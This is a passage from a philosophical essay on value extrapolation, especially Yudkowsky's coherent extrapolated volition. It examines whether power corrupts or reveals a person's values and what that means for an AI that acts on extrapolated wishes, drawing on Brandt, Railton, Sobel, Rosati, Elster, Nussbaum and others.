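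The optimist can reasonably reply that the leaders in the laboratory experiments could earn more only by leaving others with less, and had only minutes to reflect. Someone with more wealth than he could ever spend would have less reason to take from others, and might improve over centuries in ways no experiment could detect. But the optimist's argument now depends on abundance and time as well as security.

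An experiment could separate the effect of security from that of abundance. Researchers would give leaders more or less power, as before. They would also let followers vote out and fine some leaders but not others, and vary how much a leader had to give up to help a follower. If insecurity does most of the harm, gaining power should not make the secure leaders greedier, even when helping means giving up a lot. If it does make them greedier except when helping means giving up almost nothing, then abundance protects their followers, and a secure ruler would be dangerous whenever he wanted something that other people had.

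## How value extrapolation works, and where power enters it

Advocates of value extrapolation hope to predict what a person would value after centuries of reflection, without first putting him in charge. A ruler might become wiser over those centuries, but everyone else would have to live under him in the meantime. Philosophers have discussed versions of value extrapolation since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what that person would want now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of all his options.

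### Advice from a better-informed self

Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure in 1979. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, and sees which of her desires survive. Brandt counted those desires as rational. He called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it needs no therapist and consists only of facing facts and logic. He also barred other people from influencing the result through prestige, rewards, punishments or loaded language, but this rule doesn't exclude the effects of her own power over them.

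A fully informed person can be a poor model for an ignorant one, because their needs differ. crazy88, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look. In 1986 Peter Railton addressed this problem by making the informed self an advisor. In his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

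Michael Smith used the same device in 1994 to explain what people have reason to do. The advisor in his version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and her desires form a coherent whole. Smith borrows an example from Gary Watson, in which a squash player has lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If the player were calm, he would walk over and shake hands. But he is angry enough that he would lose control if he got that close, so his advisor would tell him to leave the court. Similarly, an advisor who knew that office was changing the reformer might tell her to resign while she still wanted to share power. Smith also thought that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in a given situation, whatever they had wanted at first.

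### From one person to everyone

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts from everyone alive. An AI would first work out which of their own desires people want it to count. It would then model their minds and predict how they would develop if they knew more, thought for longer and became more like the people they wish to be. It would also predict how they would influence one another, because people don't mature in isolation and contact may make them kinder.

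Yudkowsky names three ways a prediction can be uncertain or hard to accept. *Spread* is uncertainty about what a person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with it, at a medium distance she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

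The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. A firm, consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. He treats these rules as provisional.

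He expects a fair amount of agreement, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes. Hatreds also cancel out, since two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while people who love everyone want much the same thing. But he accepts that most people might turn out to be selfish. If 80% were, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could reject but not alter it. If people's wishes didn't cohere at all, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing.

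| | Whose values go in | Changes made | What comes out | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | One person's | Repeated, vivid exposure to the facts | The desires that survive | People may end up with different desires |
| Railton | One person's | Full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning | What she would want her actual self to want | Different things may be good for different people |
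| Smith | One person's | True beliefs and coherent desires | What she has reason to do | Fully rational people would agree |
| CEV | Everyone's | More knowledge, thought, self-improvement and contact with others | Shared wishes, including what system should replace the first AI | Strong agreement prevails; without it, the AI stops |

### Why the conditions and their order matter

All four procedures have a similar form. Let *s* be the starting person, including her values, beliefs and position. Each change *T*, such as learning a fact or meeting someone, turns her into a slightly different person. After *n* changes, the extrapolation is

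*E*(*s*; *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ) = what *T*ₙ(…*T*₂(*T*₁(*s*))…) would want for *s*

CEV does this for everyone, with changes that can involve many people at once, and then combines the results.

If a person's values are fixed, extrapolation changes only her beliefs and how well she reasons. She should give the same answer under any conditions that leave her equally well informed, regardless of the order in which she learned things. If her values depend on her conditions, there is no single answer until someone chooses the conditions and their order.

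Suppose the reformer gives the public's interests a weight of 0.4, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them as fully as her own. Listening at length to people hurt by her decisions moves the weight halfway to 1. A period in power halves it. If she listens first, the weight rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.35. If she holds power first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.6. The values she ends up with depend on the order of the two experiences.

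More reflection doesn't necessarily lead to a stable answer. If she alternates between listening and holding power for long enough, her original weight stops mattering, but the weight keeps switching between about 0.67 after each round of listening and about 0.33 after each period in power. The answer therefore depends on when the simulation stops.

Letting her choose which changes to undergo can make matters worse. Suppose she agrees to listen only if her weight is at least 0.3. The candidate, at 0.4, agrees and rises to 0.7, while the president, at 0.2, refuses and stays there. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.5, even though each made her own choice. These numbers are invented, and no experiment shows that power halves anyone's concern for others, but any real effect of power on values would raise the same difficulty.

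Yudkowsky discusses the order in which to extrapolate a person's improvements. She can't start by asking what definition of wisdom she would choose if she were wiser, because that question already requires a definition. He would first ask what definition she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then let that wiser person choose the next one. He accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results, as long as each result is a good place to live. He would let the programmers try at most three versions, which limits the influence they gain by picking among them to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. But a choice between two starting points takes only one bit, and it could still decide whether the candidate or the president prevails.

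Measuring spread and muddle wouldn't reveal this problem. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married, and married if she stayed single. This is muddle, and it leaves no stable standard for what is better for her. Power could have the opposite effect, so that someone prefers ruling while she rules and private life while she is a private citizen. Her wishes would look predictable and consistent in an extrapolation from either position, and nothing in the result would show that starting from the other position gives a different answer.

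### Three ways power gets in

The power a person already holds can affect the result of extrapolating their values. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become the new tribal chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about Conway's Game of Life, a simple computer simulation. Each man's wishes make sense in the life he leads, and the same may be true of a president and a citizen. CEV reduces the problem by including everyone, since few people hold much power. But it gives extra weight to strong, consistent wishes. If Guinote is right that power makes people pursue their main goal single-mindedly, the wishes of the powerful may count for more than their share of the population.

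The idealised person's abilities may also affect her as power does. Yudkowsky warns that a distant enough extrapolation might produce "a Power", a being too strong and alien for us to understand. Such a being wouldn't need anyone's help or fear anyone's criticism, and according to approach-inhibition theory, this kind of independence makes powerful people less restrained. The being wouldn't necessarily have power as defined here, because someone who only thinks and gives advice can't impose her will on anyone. But it might still feel far above other people. Experiments that only made people feel powerful have replicated poorly, which is somewhat reassuring, but no experiment has tested a gap anywhere near this large.

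In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised a related objection to ideal advisor theories. An advisor used to a near-perfect existence might see her actual self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead. One reader of crazy88's article replied that this mistake comes from judging lives as gains or losses from one's own position. Suppose the advisor's life is worth 100, her actual self's life is worth 10, and death is worth 0. The advisor may imagine living at 10 as a constant, painful loss of 90, and death as feeling like nothing. If she judged the life by how it feels to the person living it, she would prefer 10 to 0. The reply assumes that the designer of the extrapolation can recognise and remove this distortion, but a less dramatic loss of sympathy would be harder to spot.

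CEV's requirement that people grow up together helps a little, because if everyone in the simulation improves at a similar rate, nobody gets far ahead of the others. But they are all still far ahead of the real people whose future they are considering.

Finally, the idealised person may know that the AI will carry out her verdict, which gives her real power. If the AI extrapolates only her and obeys the result, she is like a leader in the dictator game, except that her followers are everyone alive and her options are almost unlimited. In CEV she is one of about eight billion people, so her verdict changes little. The fewer people the AI extrapolates, the more power each of them has. Yudkowsky notes a milder version of the problem, in which living people who understood how their choices affected the extrapolation might try to manipulate it for childish ends.

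### Hiding the stakes

An obvious precaution is to simulate a person's reflection without telling her that anyone will act on it. To see how much this achieves, we can write

verdict = *f*(*h*, *g*, *a*)

where *h* is the power she held before the simulation, *g* is how far her abilities have outgrown other people's, and *a* is how much authority she thinks her verdict has. Hiding the stakes sets *a* to zero but leaves *h* and *g* as they were. A president who thinks she is taking part in a philosophy seminar no longer has generals to pay or an election to win, but she still has whatever values three years of ruling by decree gave her. After a thousand years of study, she will also know more than anyone alive, whatever we tell her about the purpose of the seminar.

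Hiding the stakes also conflicts with the rest of the procedure. She isn't fully informed if she doesn't know something as relevant as the fact that an AI will carry out her verdict. She might also be intelligent enough to guess it from repeated questions about the future of the world. Secrecy could also remove a useful sense of responsibility, and she may answer carelessly if she thinks she is only doing an exercise. That sense of responsibility may be what made Kim and Guinote's gallery managers slightly stricter about rules than their assistants.

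### Whether one advisor can understand both lives

An advisor who compares a life in power with a life without it has to understand both. Sobel argued that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another fairly. Someone who has been president can't find out what it is like never to have ruled. The best remedy he found was for the advisor to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and an ordinary citizen's contentment might seem dull to someone who also remembers commanding an army. Sobel added that recovering so many memories might drive the advisor mad.

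He also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible advisors who may disagree. crazy88 and the co-author reply with an idea inspired by Nick Bostrom, in which versions of the person from different times and life paths vote and trade in a parliament. No member has to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia. They admit that if most possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random would produce a mad majority. For the same reason, a parliament could have too many rulers if most of the simulated paths led through high office. No member would have lived all the lives under discussion, either. They think this matters less for extrapolation than for ideal advisor theories, because a theory of what is good for people has to be right in every case, while an extrapolation only has to estimate their values well enough to produce a good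 outcome.

Connie Rosati doubted in 1995 that any single advisor could fully appreciate very different lives and still choose between them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains that choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change what you like, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity does, because each life develops some feelings and suppresses others. An advisor who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

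Rosati also argues that people may have no reason to care what their advisor thinks. To understand how a blunt man hurts his friends, his advisor must be able to empathise with them. If the man himself can't, the advice may mean nothing to him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of himself recommends chocolate pie. Similarly, an advisor who fully felt what a tyrant's subjects suffer might tell the tyrant to resign, and he might not care.

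Norlin suggests that a theory could require only as much information as the person is capable of having. The advisor would then be closer to the actual person, and less likely to look down on her. But if years of power have left a ruler unable to imagine his subjects' lives, his advisor would share that limitation.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. A blunt man who wants to become kinder then has a reason to listen to a kinder advisor. This answer would also help the reformer as long as she still wants to be someone who shares power, even if she doesn't feel like sharing it today. It would not help if holding office had changed her ideals too.

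David Velleman objected in 1988 that "full information" can take many forms. The same facts can move us differently as statistics, photographs or stories, so Brandt's demand for vivid information doesn't determine what a person would end up wanting. A ruler who reads about a famine in a table of grain deliveries and one who walks through a starving village could both learn how many people had died and still come to want different things. Showing both rulers the table and the village might bring them closer, but someone would still have to decide the order and how long they spent on each.

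### When the idealised selves disagree

One philosopher who is attracted to such theories imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's idealised self should have read it. She would call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. If what is valuable for her depends only on what her idealised self would want, no further fact settles whether that self should have read the novel.

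Experience of power raises the same problem. Suppose people who rule for years come to love it. Full information about the presidency seems to include knowing what it is like to be president, but gaining that knowledge may also create the love of power. The advisor might have discovered how good ruling is, or ruling might have corrupted her.

We could let the actual person choose the procedure for extrapolating her values, but she may be torn about it or choose badly. Letting her idealised self choose is circular, because we need a procedure to work out who that is. We could accept any procedure that she would approve of after going through it, but this test is too easy to pass, because a process that made someone love power would probably also make her glad to have gone through it.

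The philosopher's most hopeful reply is that different procedures may largely agree. Hardly any of a person's plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so she can safely rule out those aims even if the selves disagree about much else. The philosopher also suggests treating these selves as advisors she is free to ignore. That is sensible for someone making up her own mind, but less useful for an AI that has to act on the result, because somebody must first decide which advisors it should follow.

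Agreement between idealised selves is also weaker evidence if they have all experienced similar conditions. If every version has godlike abilities and knows that the world will obey, they may agree partly because power has affected them in the same way. Agreement between versions with very different amounts of power would be more reassuring.

### Doing without a common answer

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the search for a hidden goal that all humanity shares. They think CEV wrongly treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. Drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, they argue that people hold the detailed morality of their own culture, rather than one built on a shared human core, and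 feel as strongly about its local rules as about anything they share with outsiders. In their view, a morality that pleased everyone would have very little content.

Leibo and colleagues also deny that there is one correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts. For example, many communities distrust decisions based on long chains of hypothetical steps, because such chains leave room for self-serving mistakes. If Leibo and colleagues are right, even letting the simulated people think for longer is not a neutral change, since someone has to choose how they think.

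The criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. But in that case he would try another reasonable definition of what people want, and give up if that failed too. Leibo and colleagues would ask how people who disagree can live together, since societies already manage this through courts, legislatures and social norms. They want decisions about shared AI systems to keep the losing side engaged, so that conflicts don't escalate.

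That draws attention to who loses, and so to who already has power. But powerful people can also shape the institutions that settle conflicts. The reformer, for example, decides whether her country's parliament and courts can overrule her. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms against discussing politics can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is.

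In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, without imposing one idealised conception of the good life. They accept that there can be several good outcomes and that what makes a life good varies with culture and circumstances, though they note that large surveys find some common ingredients, such as social connection. Users and communities would choose their own aims, and many institutions would share oversight. A user could authorise an AI to hold her to her long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish this from experts choosing those goals for her.

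Spreading out oversight should make it harder for any one person's values to govern everyone else. But power can still influence the aims that users choose for themselves. If the reformer authorised an AI to follow her aims while she was a candidate, she might try to change its instructions once she was president. The AI would then have two sets of aims from the same user, and respecting her choice would not settle which to follow.

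## Whether power corrupts values or reveals them

If the reformer gives an AI one set of instructions as a candidate and another as president, the AI needs a reason to follow one rather than the other. People who say that power corrupts usually favor the candidate's instructions, because they think she had good values and lost them. People who say that power reveals values may favor the president's, because they think office brought out what she had always wanted. If an evolutionary explanation of corruption is right, both groups may be describing the same change.

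### An honest reformer who can't see what is coming

In 2008, four years after proposing CEV, Yudkowsky offered an explanation of why power corrupts. Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take several wives and give his children extra meat would have left more descendants than a selfless chief. But nobody becomes chief by announcing that plan, and people often catch those who lie about it. Natural selection could therefore favour young men who honestly believe that the old chiefs are corrupt and that the tribe needs new ones. When such a man wins, he enjoys power more than he expected. Extra wives seem to him a fair reward for his work, and his own children seem more deserving than other people's.

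Being sincere while seeking power and exploiting it after winning is a conditional strategy, an evolved disposition to behave differently in different situations. Suppose an honest believer has a 30% chance of becoming chief and a liar has a 10% chance. A chief who exploits his position has six extra children, and a selfless chief has one. On average, a liar who exploits the position then has 0.6 extra children (10% of six), and a believer who stays selfless has 0.3 (30% of one). A man who is sincere until he wins and exploitative afterwards has 1.8 (30% of six). The numbers are invented, but the conditional strategy does best whenever sincerity helps people win power and exploiting power helps them reproduce.

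The young rebel has a capacity to enjoy power that nothing has triggered yet, and he would be less convincing if he knew about it. He has no secret plan, and Yudkowsky stresses that the rebel isn't trying to maximise his descendants, even unconsciously. Everyone may have inherited this capacity, so Yudkowsky warns readers not to think of corrupt rulers as a different kind of person.

He describes feeling it himself. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he wrote a story about the experience. He realised that he could make the reporter look bad by presenting only his own side, and that nobody would correct him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that he compares to the thrill of a discovery. He recognised what was happening, sat still, and felt the pleasure fade within minutes.

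Yudkowsky concludes that people can resist the temptation of power, but he doesn't conclude that those who resist it should rule. He thinks they should look for ways to avoid seizing power, and he admires George Washington more for giving it up than for how he governed. One reader added that people like to collect stories about temptations they resisted, so even a chief who abused his power might have plenty of such stories.

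### Problems with the evolutionary explanation

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that foragers lived in fairly equal bands, where adult men stopped one another from gaining too much power. If hardly anyone ruled, natural selection had little chance to shape how rulers behave. His account can survive this objection, because the men would have had no need to restrain one another if none of them had wanted power, and even slight influence over food or marriages could affect how many children a man had. A taste for power that evolved when there was little to be had might have extreme effects in a president, much as a taste for sugar does in someone who lives near a supermarket.

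People also seem to differ in how they respond to power. For example, generosity in dictator games is partly heritable. Natural selection can maintain several types of people in a population if each does best while it is rare. A ruthless person prospers among trusting people, but does worse once ruthless people are common enough for others to recognise them. A leader's character would then depend on which types an institution promotes, rather than on a response to power that everyone shares. A technology company, an election and a Communist party may promote different types.

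Some tyrants' lives don't fit Yudkowsky's evolutionary account well. We would expect harems and pampered children, but Hitler and Stalin indulged themselves far less than they could have. They used their power mostly to get more of it and to destroy people they considered enemies. Yudkowsky's defenders could say that people evolved a taste for dominance itself, which used to lead to more children and no longer does. But then the account would fit almost anything a ruler does with power, so it would predict very little.

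Power may corrupt people simply by changing their incentives. People of roughly equal strength need rules for settling their conflicts, and each usually does best by following them. Someone much stronger than everyone else can push the others aside instead. This would be true of any creatures with conflicting wishes, however they evolved. But incentives don't explain why some people enjoy commanding others even when they gain nothing else from it.

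An experiment could test one part of Yudkowsky's account, that the young reformer is sincere. Researchers would ask people to predict how they would treat followers, offer to pay them for accuracy, and then give some of them power. Liars would correctly predict their own selfishness and collect the money, while sincere reformers would lose it because they would behave worse than they expected. The payment would have to be small, or people might behave well to make their predictions come true.

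### Altruism as a mask

In 2024 Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, asked why people say that power corrupts when "power reveals" may be at least as true. He had been reading about Mao and the early Chinese Communists, who seemed sincere about learning democracy from the West before they took power. He came to think that altruism is a mask people evolved to wear while it is useful and to drop once they have enough power. Mao is a doubtful example, because he had overseen violent purges long before he ruled China.

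One reply traced morality to four sources. People feel empathy, mostly for those close to them. They have an intuitive sense that they should cooperate with people who reason as they do. They don't want to become the kind of person who does certain things. And they follow their culture's standards because doing so benefits them, often while telling themselves they have better reasons. Only this last source fits Dai's description of a mask. A president who no longer had to please anyone might stop following custom but still hate being someone who breaks promises. Her empathy might survive too, though it would do little for the millions of people she never meets.

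Another critic argued that Caesar rose by organising violence rather than by being kind, so altruism can't have evolved as a route to power. Dai answered that our genes allow for several moral values and each culture emphasises some of them. People follow the local morality while it helps them rise, and in some societies that morality prizes altruism. This makes his theory more about conformity than altruism. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because a historian could call any ruler's earlier principles a mask.

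Matthew Barnett thinks people are better described as ordinarily selfish than as evil. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), he predicts that people with obedient AI would use it as they use money, mainly to consume more. The median American household spends about 3% of its budget on gifts and charity. Many people say they dislike animal suffering, yet most eat meat. If Barnett is right, power neither corrupts people's values nor reveals them, because how people rank their own comfort against other people's needs is already visible, and power only increases the effects of that ranking.

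Barnett and Dai disagree partly about what "evil" means. Barnett reserves the word for people who want to cause harm for its own sake, while Dai also uses it for someone who kills thousands to stay in office. They also disagree about what wealth does to people. Dai had once expected people to become more generous as they grew richer, because their selfish wants would run out. He pointed out that billionaires consume a smaller share of their income than most people do, and he couldn't imagine what anyone would buy for himself with a large part of a solar system. Barnett answered that people today are far richer than their ancestors and not obviously more generous.

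Dai's expectation is plausible for food and houses, but he worried about status. People who want to rank above others can't all have what they want, however rich they become. Similarly, a president who wants obedience can get it only from other people.

### The same facts under two descriptions

Suppose the reformer is sincere throughout. She gives the public's interests a weight of 0.4 as a candidate and 0.2 as president, and would return to 0.4 if she lost office. Someone who thinks power corrupts values would say that she had a good value and power damaged it. Someone who thinks power reveals them would say that her real weight was always 0.2, and that she added another 0.2 while she needed support. They agree about everything she has done and felt and everything she will do, so Yudkowsky's conditional strategy and Dai's mask could be the same disposition.

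Other versions of the two readings do disagree about facts. If the candidate privately knew that she cared less than she claimed, she was lying, and her diary might show it. If she was altruistic only to win support, she should have been less altruistic whenever nobody was watching, even before she had power. But if she also deceived herself, and stopped only when she gained power, no observation can distinguish this from corruption.

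Water is liquid in a warm room and solid in a freezer, and we don't ask whether the freezer corrupts it or reveals it. We ask this about people and power because we have to decide which of their wishes to act on. Once we know what the reformer wants in every position, we still have to decide which of her values should guide a decision when they conflict, and more psychology may not settle that.

### Reasons to discount the president's values

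When the president was a candidate, she would have been appalled by the values she holds now. This seems a good reason to treat her love of power as something that happened to her and not as part of who she is.

But the president rejects the candidate's values too, and it isn't obvious why the earlier verdict should take priority. If earlier views always did, a teenager could overrule the adult he becomes, and a zealot who vowed never to doubt would have to keep his faith forever. Voters relied on the candidate's promises, which is a strong reason to hold the president to them, but it doesn't show which values are really hers. And if Yudkowsky is right, the candidate didn't know what having power would be like when she rejected the president's values. Her verdict would carry more weight if the president still shared it and wished she could stop loving power.

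Another reason to discount powerful people's values is that power may make people worse at understanding others. The best-known laboratory evidence for this has replicated poorly, but presidents do have aides who flatter them. However, value extrapolation is already meant to correct ignorance. Suppose an AI showed a president everything her citizens suffer, and she understood it as well as they do. If she then wanted to share power, we would not need to discount her values, and if she still wanted to rule by decree, her earlier lack of understanding would not be a reason to discount them.

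The president's judgement is also suspect because it serves her own interests. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". He argues that if seizing power feels selfless, that feeling may be poor evidence that it would help anyone else, because people may have evolved to feel that way regardless.

Bayes' theorem shows how little such a feeling could be worth. Suppose that 10% of presidents who consider overstaying would really do their country good by staying. Staying seems right to 95% of these presidents, but also to 80% of the others. The odds that a president who feels she should stay is right are

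1/9 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 0.13

which is a probability of about 12%. Her conviction has raised the chance by less than two percentage points. Yudkowsky draws the odd-sounding conclusion that people shouldn't cheat to gain power for the good of the group, even in cases where doing so really would benefit it.

The argument gives strong grounds for doubting the president's belief that the country needs her. But it doesn't undermine her enjoyment of ruling, which isn't a belief about the country and so can't be mistaken about it. Discounting the enjoyment as well would require a further argument that its origin makes it less worthy of satisfaction.

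### Reasons to count them

The main argument that power reveals values is that pressure from other people shapes what those with little power want. A candidate has to please donors, colleagues and voters, and may adopt their values without noticing. If she becomes president and no longer depends on them, she can find out what she herself cares about.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay by Habryka, argues that an autocrat may get no pleasure from the things he does to stay in office, such as faking elections and watching his generals. Habryka therefore distinguishes giving such a ruler more power from working out what he would want if he no longer had to defend his power. In the second case, Habryka expects most rulers to want a world full of flourishing people.

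Readers objected that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. One reader knew scholarship winners, chosen partly for leadership potential, who relished crushing other people's wills. Another reader thought that people can come to value their means as ends, so someone who has relied on ruthlessness for years may go on defending it after he no longer needs it. A zealot might keep wanting sinners to burn in hell after he stops believing in God, because punishment has become part of his idea of a just world.

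Habryka replied that people get bored, imagine how their lives could have gone differently, and try not to be ruled by accidents of circumstance, so reflection should remove many of these wishes. If so, it might also remove some of the candidate's love of courts and parliaments, since she acquired that in particular circumstances too.

Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that secure power would improve most people, but he accepts that no ruler so far has had it. The reformer who became president doesn't have it either. She has exchanged a candidate's pressures for a president's, and now has generals and party bosses to satisfy. So the argument supports only a hypothetical version of her who is completely secure.

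### Wants that shrink to fit

The candidate's values may also be less reliable than they look, because people adjust their wishes to what they can get. In the early 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why justice should aim at satisfying people's wants if a lack of options has already shaped them. If only wants mattered, keeping the fox from the grapes would do him no harm, because he no longer wants them.

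Elster used the fable of the fox and the sour grapes to explain adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. It happens without their noticing, unlike a Stoic's deliberate effort to want less. Extrapolation would treat two versions of the fox differently. If he believes the grapes are sour, tasting one will correct him, but if he has just stopped wanting grapes, he has made no mistake, and information may not change what he wants.

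Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She discusses a woman who found her husband's abuse painful and bad but put up with it because she thought women had to. It didn't occur to her that he was violating her rights. Nussbaum thinks the woman's willingness to endure abuse shouldn't count in policy the way a wish to protect one's body does.

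Some critics of this literature deny that such women prefer the lives they have. On their view, the women are making the best of poor options, and would choose differently if they had better ones and knew about them. If so, the women's values never shrank, and their behaviour reflected their incentives or information. Other critics think that many adapted preferences are reasonable, and would discount only those that the person rejects after considering them. This brings back the problem of whose judgment counts.

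Powerlessness can harm people's characters as well as their hopes. DesAutels draws on the philosopher Lisa Tessman, who uses the term "burdened virtues" for the virtues that people need to resist oppression, because oppression restricts their lives and damages them morally. The candidate wasn't oppressed, but she may have admired limits on presidents partly because they protected her from the president of the day. Her values before she took office were suited to someone with little power, so they aren't a natural baseline that power later disturbed.

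### A prisoner whose wishes grow

Suppose a man has spent twenty years in prison. He wants a cell with a window, a quiet neighbour and a letter once a week. When a visitor asks about life outside, he says he wouldn't know what to do with a house and would hate to become one of those people who always want more. Within two years of his release, he wants a house of his own, a better job and a say in how the town runs its buses.

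Almost everyone would side with the free man. Extrapolating only from the wishes he had in prison might have got him no more than a nicer cell. But like the reformer, he gained options, came to want more, and became someone he had once said he wouldn't like to be. The table applies four possible rules to both cases.

| Rule | Reformer | Released prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Follow what the earlier self wanted | Candidate | Prisoner |
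| Follow what the later self wants | President | Free man |
| Follow whichever self is under less pressure | Unclear while generals can remove her | Free man |
| Follow whichever self leaves other people freer | Candidate | Free man |

Most of us would like a rule that supports both the candidate and the free man, and only the rule about other people's freedom does. The free man's wishes mainly concern his own life, and when he wants better buses he has to persuade his neighbours. The president wants to make decisions for a whole country and stop anyone from overruling her. If the free man also came to want his wife to obey him, we would not treat that wish as a healthy result of freedom, even though he had acquired it in the same way as his other wishes.

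So our choice between the two selves seems to depend much more on what they want and whom it affects than on how they came to want it. Nussbaum openly makes this kind of judgement by starting from a list of capabilities that she thinks everyone should have. Such judgements are more awkward for value extrapolation, which is supposed to discover what people want without the designer deciding in advance which wishes are good. A designer who chose the candidate for leaving others freer would be adding a moral principle of her own, perhaps a good one, that she couldn't claim to have found in the reformer's mind.

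### Whether its origin can discredit a value

One way to avoid adding such a principle would be to show that the love of power has a disreputable origin. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate this type of argument by asking the reader to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learning that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the reader no longer has any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill in that it shaped our values without regard to what is truly valuable, and our values are therefore unjustified.

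Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution gives us reason to doubt egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Natural selection easily explains why people put themselves first, but not why anyone would care equally about distant strangers. If they are right, the president's love of power is suspect, but the candidate's concern for the public may not be.

If Yudkowsky is right, an argument that discredits the president's values because of their self-serving origin would also discredit the candidate's. In his story, a young rebel's honest concern for the whole tribe helps him win the power that he then exploits. That concern spread because it helped people like him have more children, just as the love of power did. Dai's account of the mask has the same implication, because he thinks altruism evolved while it was useful to the altruist.

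Other philosophers accept something close to that result. Richard Joyce argues that moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved to promote cooperation, so we can explain them without supposing that any are true. Sharon Street points out that knowing moral truths wouldn't have helped our ancestors reproduce, and concludes that our values would match such truths only by a very unlikely coincidence. Critics object that this kind of reasoning would also discredit many other beliefs. Dale and Saad add that it may be more sensible to reject an argument than to give up most of our beliefs because of it.

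Debunking also assumes that there is some truth that values can fail to match. Street uses her argument to support the view that moral facts depend on our attitudes, so that creatures who had evolved differently would have had different moral facts. Value extrapolation doesn't need a truth beyond what people care about either. If there is no such truth, the president's love of power can't be unreliable in the way the baobab belief is, because there is no independent fact it could fail to match.

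The president may still care where her love of power came from. If she learned that she enjoys ruling because men who enjoyed it in the past fathered more children, she might be disgusted and want to be rid of that love. An extrapolation could include her response to this fact, but it should also include the candidate's response to an evolutionary explanation of her altruism. Either of them might not mind, just as most parents wouldn't mind learning that they love their children because of natural selection.

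Debunking arguments can matter even if they are wrong. Dale and Saad point out that such arguments may reasonably affect our confidence in different moral views, and so which values we would want an AI to follow. They favour a parliamentary approach, which generally represents competing views instead of choosing one.

### Giving neither self the last word

If a person's self before gaining power and their self afterward have equal claims to represent them, perhaps extrapolation should count the values of both. This fits the evidence for a conditional strategy, in which caring about others when weak and caring less when strong are equally part of the same person. The designer also doesn't have to decide which self is real.

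The difficulty is deciding how much say each of the reformer's past and present selves should get. Suppose they sit in a parliament with one seat for every year of her adult life. If she took office at fifty, her selves from before then would hold about thirty seats, and she could outvote them by ruling until she was past eighty. Giving the candidate and the president equal votes would avoid that, but it might produce deadlock, and it would ignore everyone she could have been with more power than a candidate and less than a president.

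We could also act only on what both selves want. The candidate and the president both want vaccinated children, working railways and no civil war, so an AI could help with those whichever self's wishes it was following. But the prisoner and the free man might agree on little more than quiet neighbours and regular letters. Acting only on those shared wishes would leave him with roughly what he had in prison, so the rule isn't neutral for someone who had learned to want less there.

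In the reformer's case, a rule requiring her earlier and present selves to agree would favour existing law. As president, she wants an amendment that would let her run again, but as a candidate she would have opposed it, so the amendment fails and she has to leave at the end of her term. The courts bill also fails, because as president she no longer wants it, so she can go on ruling by decree until she leaves. If her country had never had a term limit, the same rule would let her stay in office for life.

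## Ways to represent values that vary with power

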